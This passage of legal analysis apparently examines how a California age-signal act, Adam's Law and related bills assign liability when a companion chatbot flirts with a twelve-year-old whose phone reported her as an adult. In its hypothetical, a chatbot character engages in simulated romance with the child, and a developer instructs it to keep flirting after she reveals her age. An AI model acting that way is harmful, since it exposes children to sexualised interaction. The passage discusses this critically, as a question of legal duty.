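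**The operating system's maker** asked for an age at setup and sent the answer it received. If that was a good-faith effort, the maker isn't liable under the act for the wrong signal or for the chatbot's behaviour. The parents could try an ordinary negligence claim, perhaps arguing that the maker should have asked again when the phone's user changed, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the broad reading of the shield and then show that the company owed their daughter a duty.

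If the mother had only lent her phone to the girl for the evening, the signal would have been correct, because it describes the device's primary user. The rule on shared devices would then shield every company from liability under the act. That is reasonable for a family tablet, but it means the signal does not protect the child.

**The app store** had to request the signal and pass it on, and it did. The act wouldn't have required the store to stop the girl from downloading an app rated for adults, even if the signal had correctly reported that she was under 13. The store has the same shield as the operating system and could also invoke Section 230. The parents' best argument would be that they are suing over the store's own conduct, such as advertising the chatbot to children, not over a wrong signal or something the developer did.

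**The app developer** received an adult signal and can argue that the law treats it as having known that the girl was an adult. Whether this argument works depends on what else it knew. If she once told the character that she was twelve, the developer could dismiss the message as role play. It would have much more trouble dismissing an email from her mother to customer support that gave the girl's age, which is close to one of the act's own examples of clear and convincing information. If it ignored that email, it would probably lose its good-faith shield and face penalties under both laws.

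If the developer had no such evidence, the parents could point out that Adam's Law defines a child as anyone under 18, whatever the operator believed. A developer whose chatbot is open to teenagers and flirts with a twelve-year-old has arguably breached its duty to prevent simulated romance. The developer would answer that it determined her age as the law prescribes, and that section 1798.503(c) excuses it when the signal is wrong. Her claim under Adam's Law could therefore depend on how far section 1798.503(c), part of a different statute, protects the developer.

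A developer that bans children has a stronger defence, because most of Adam's Law applies only to an operator that "allows child users once age has been determined". If the app admits only adults and the signal wrongly identified the girl as one, the developer may owe her none of the protections she could sue over. This gives the maker of a sexualised chatbot a reason to ban minors and rely on the signal. The ban would be good if it kept children out, but it often won't when the signal is based on a typed birth date.

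The parents would still have a negligence claim, which they should base on the character's design rather than the age check. The act excuses a developer for a wrong signal and for the operating system's conduct, but not for the developer's own conduct, such as instructing a character to keep flirting after a user has mentioned her sixth-grade teacher.

The act defines a developer as someone who owns an app in a store, or who maintains or controls its hosting there. AB 1856 also excludes software components that nobody offers to consumers as a stand-alone app. A model provider that only rents out its model is therefore not a developer, so it has neither the duty to request the age signal nor the liability shield. A provider that owns the app, as OpenAI owns ChatGPT, has both.

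The act may also make it harder for the model provider to help, because it bars a developer from sharing the signal with another company except for a purpose the act requires. Suppose the girl's phone had correctly reported that she was under 13, and the developer wanted to tell the model provider so that it could apply a stricter filter. The developer could argue that the act requires it to use the signal to comply with other laws, including Adam's Law, and that sharing the signal serves that purpose. A cautious lawyer might still advise against sharing it. If the provider offers a stricter filter, the developer could instead request it without giving a reason. Still, the legislature should have expressly allowed developers to share a user's age bracket for safety.

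The parents could sue the model provider for negligence or over a defective product, and this act would give it no immunity. Under AB 316, the provider couldn't argue in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. It could argue that it never received the girl's age and had no right to request it. That would be a reasonable defence if she never mentioned her age, but a weaker one if she did, because its model would have processed the message.
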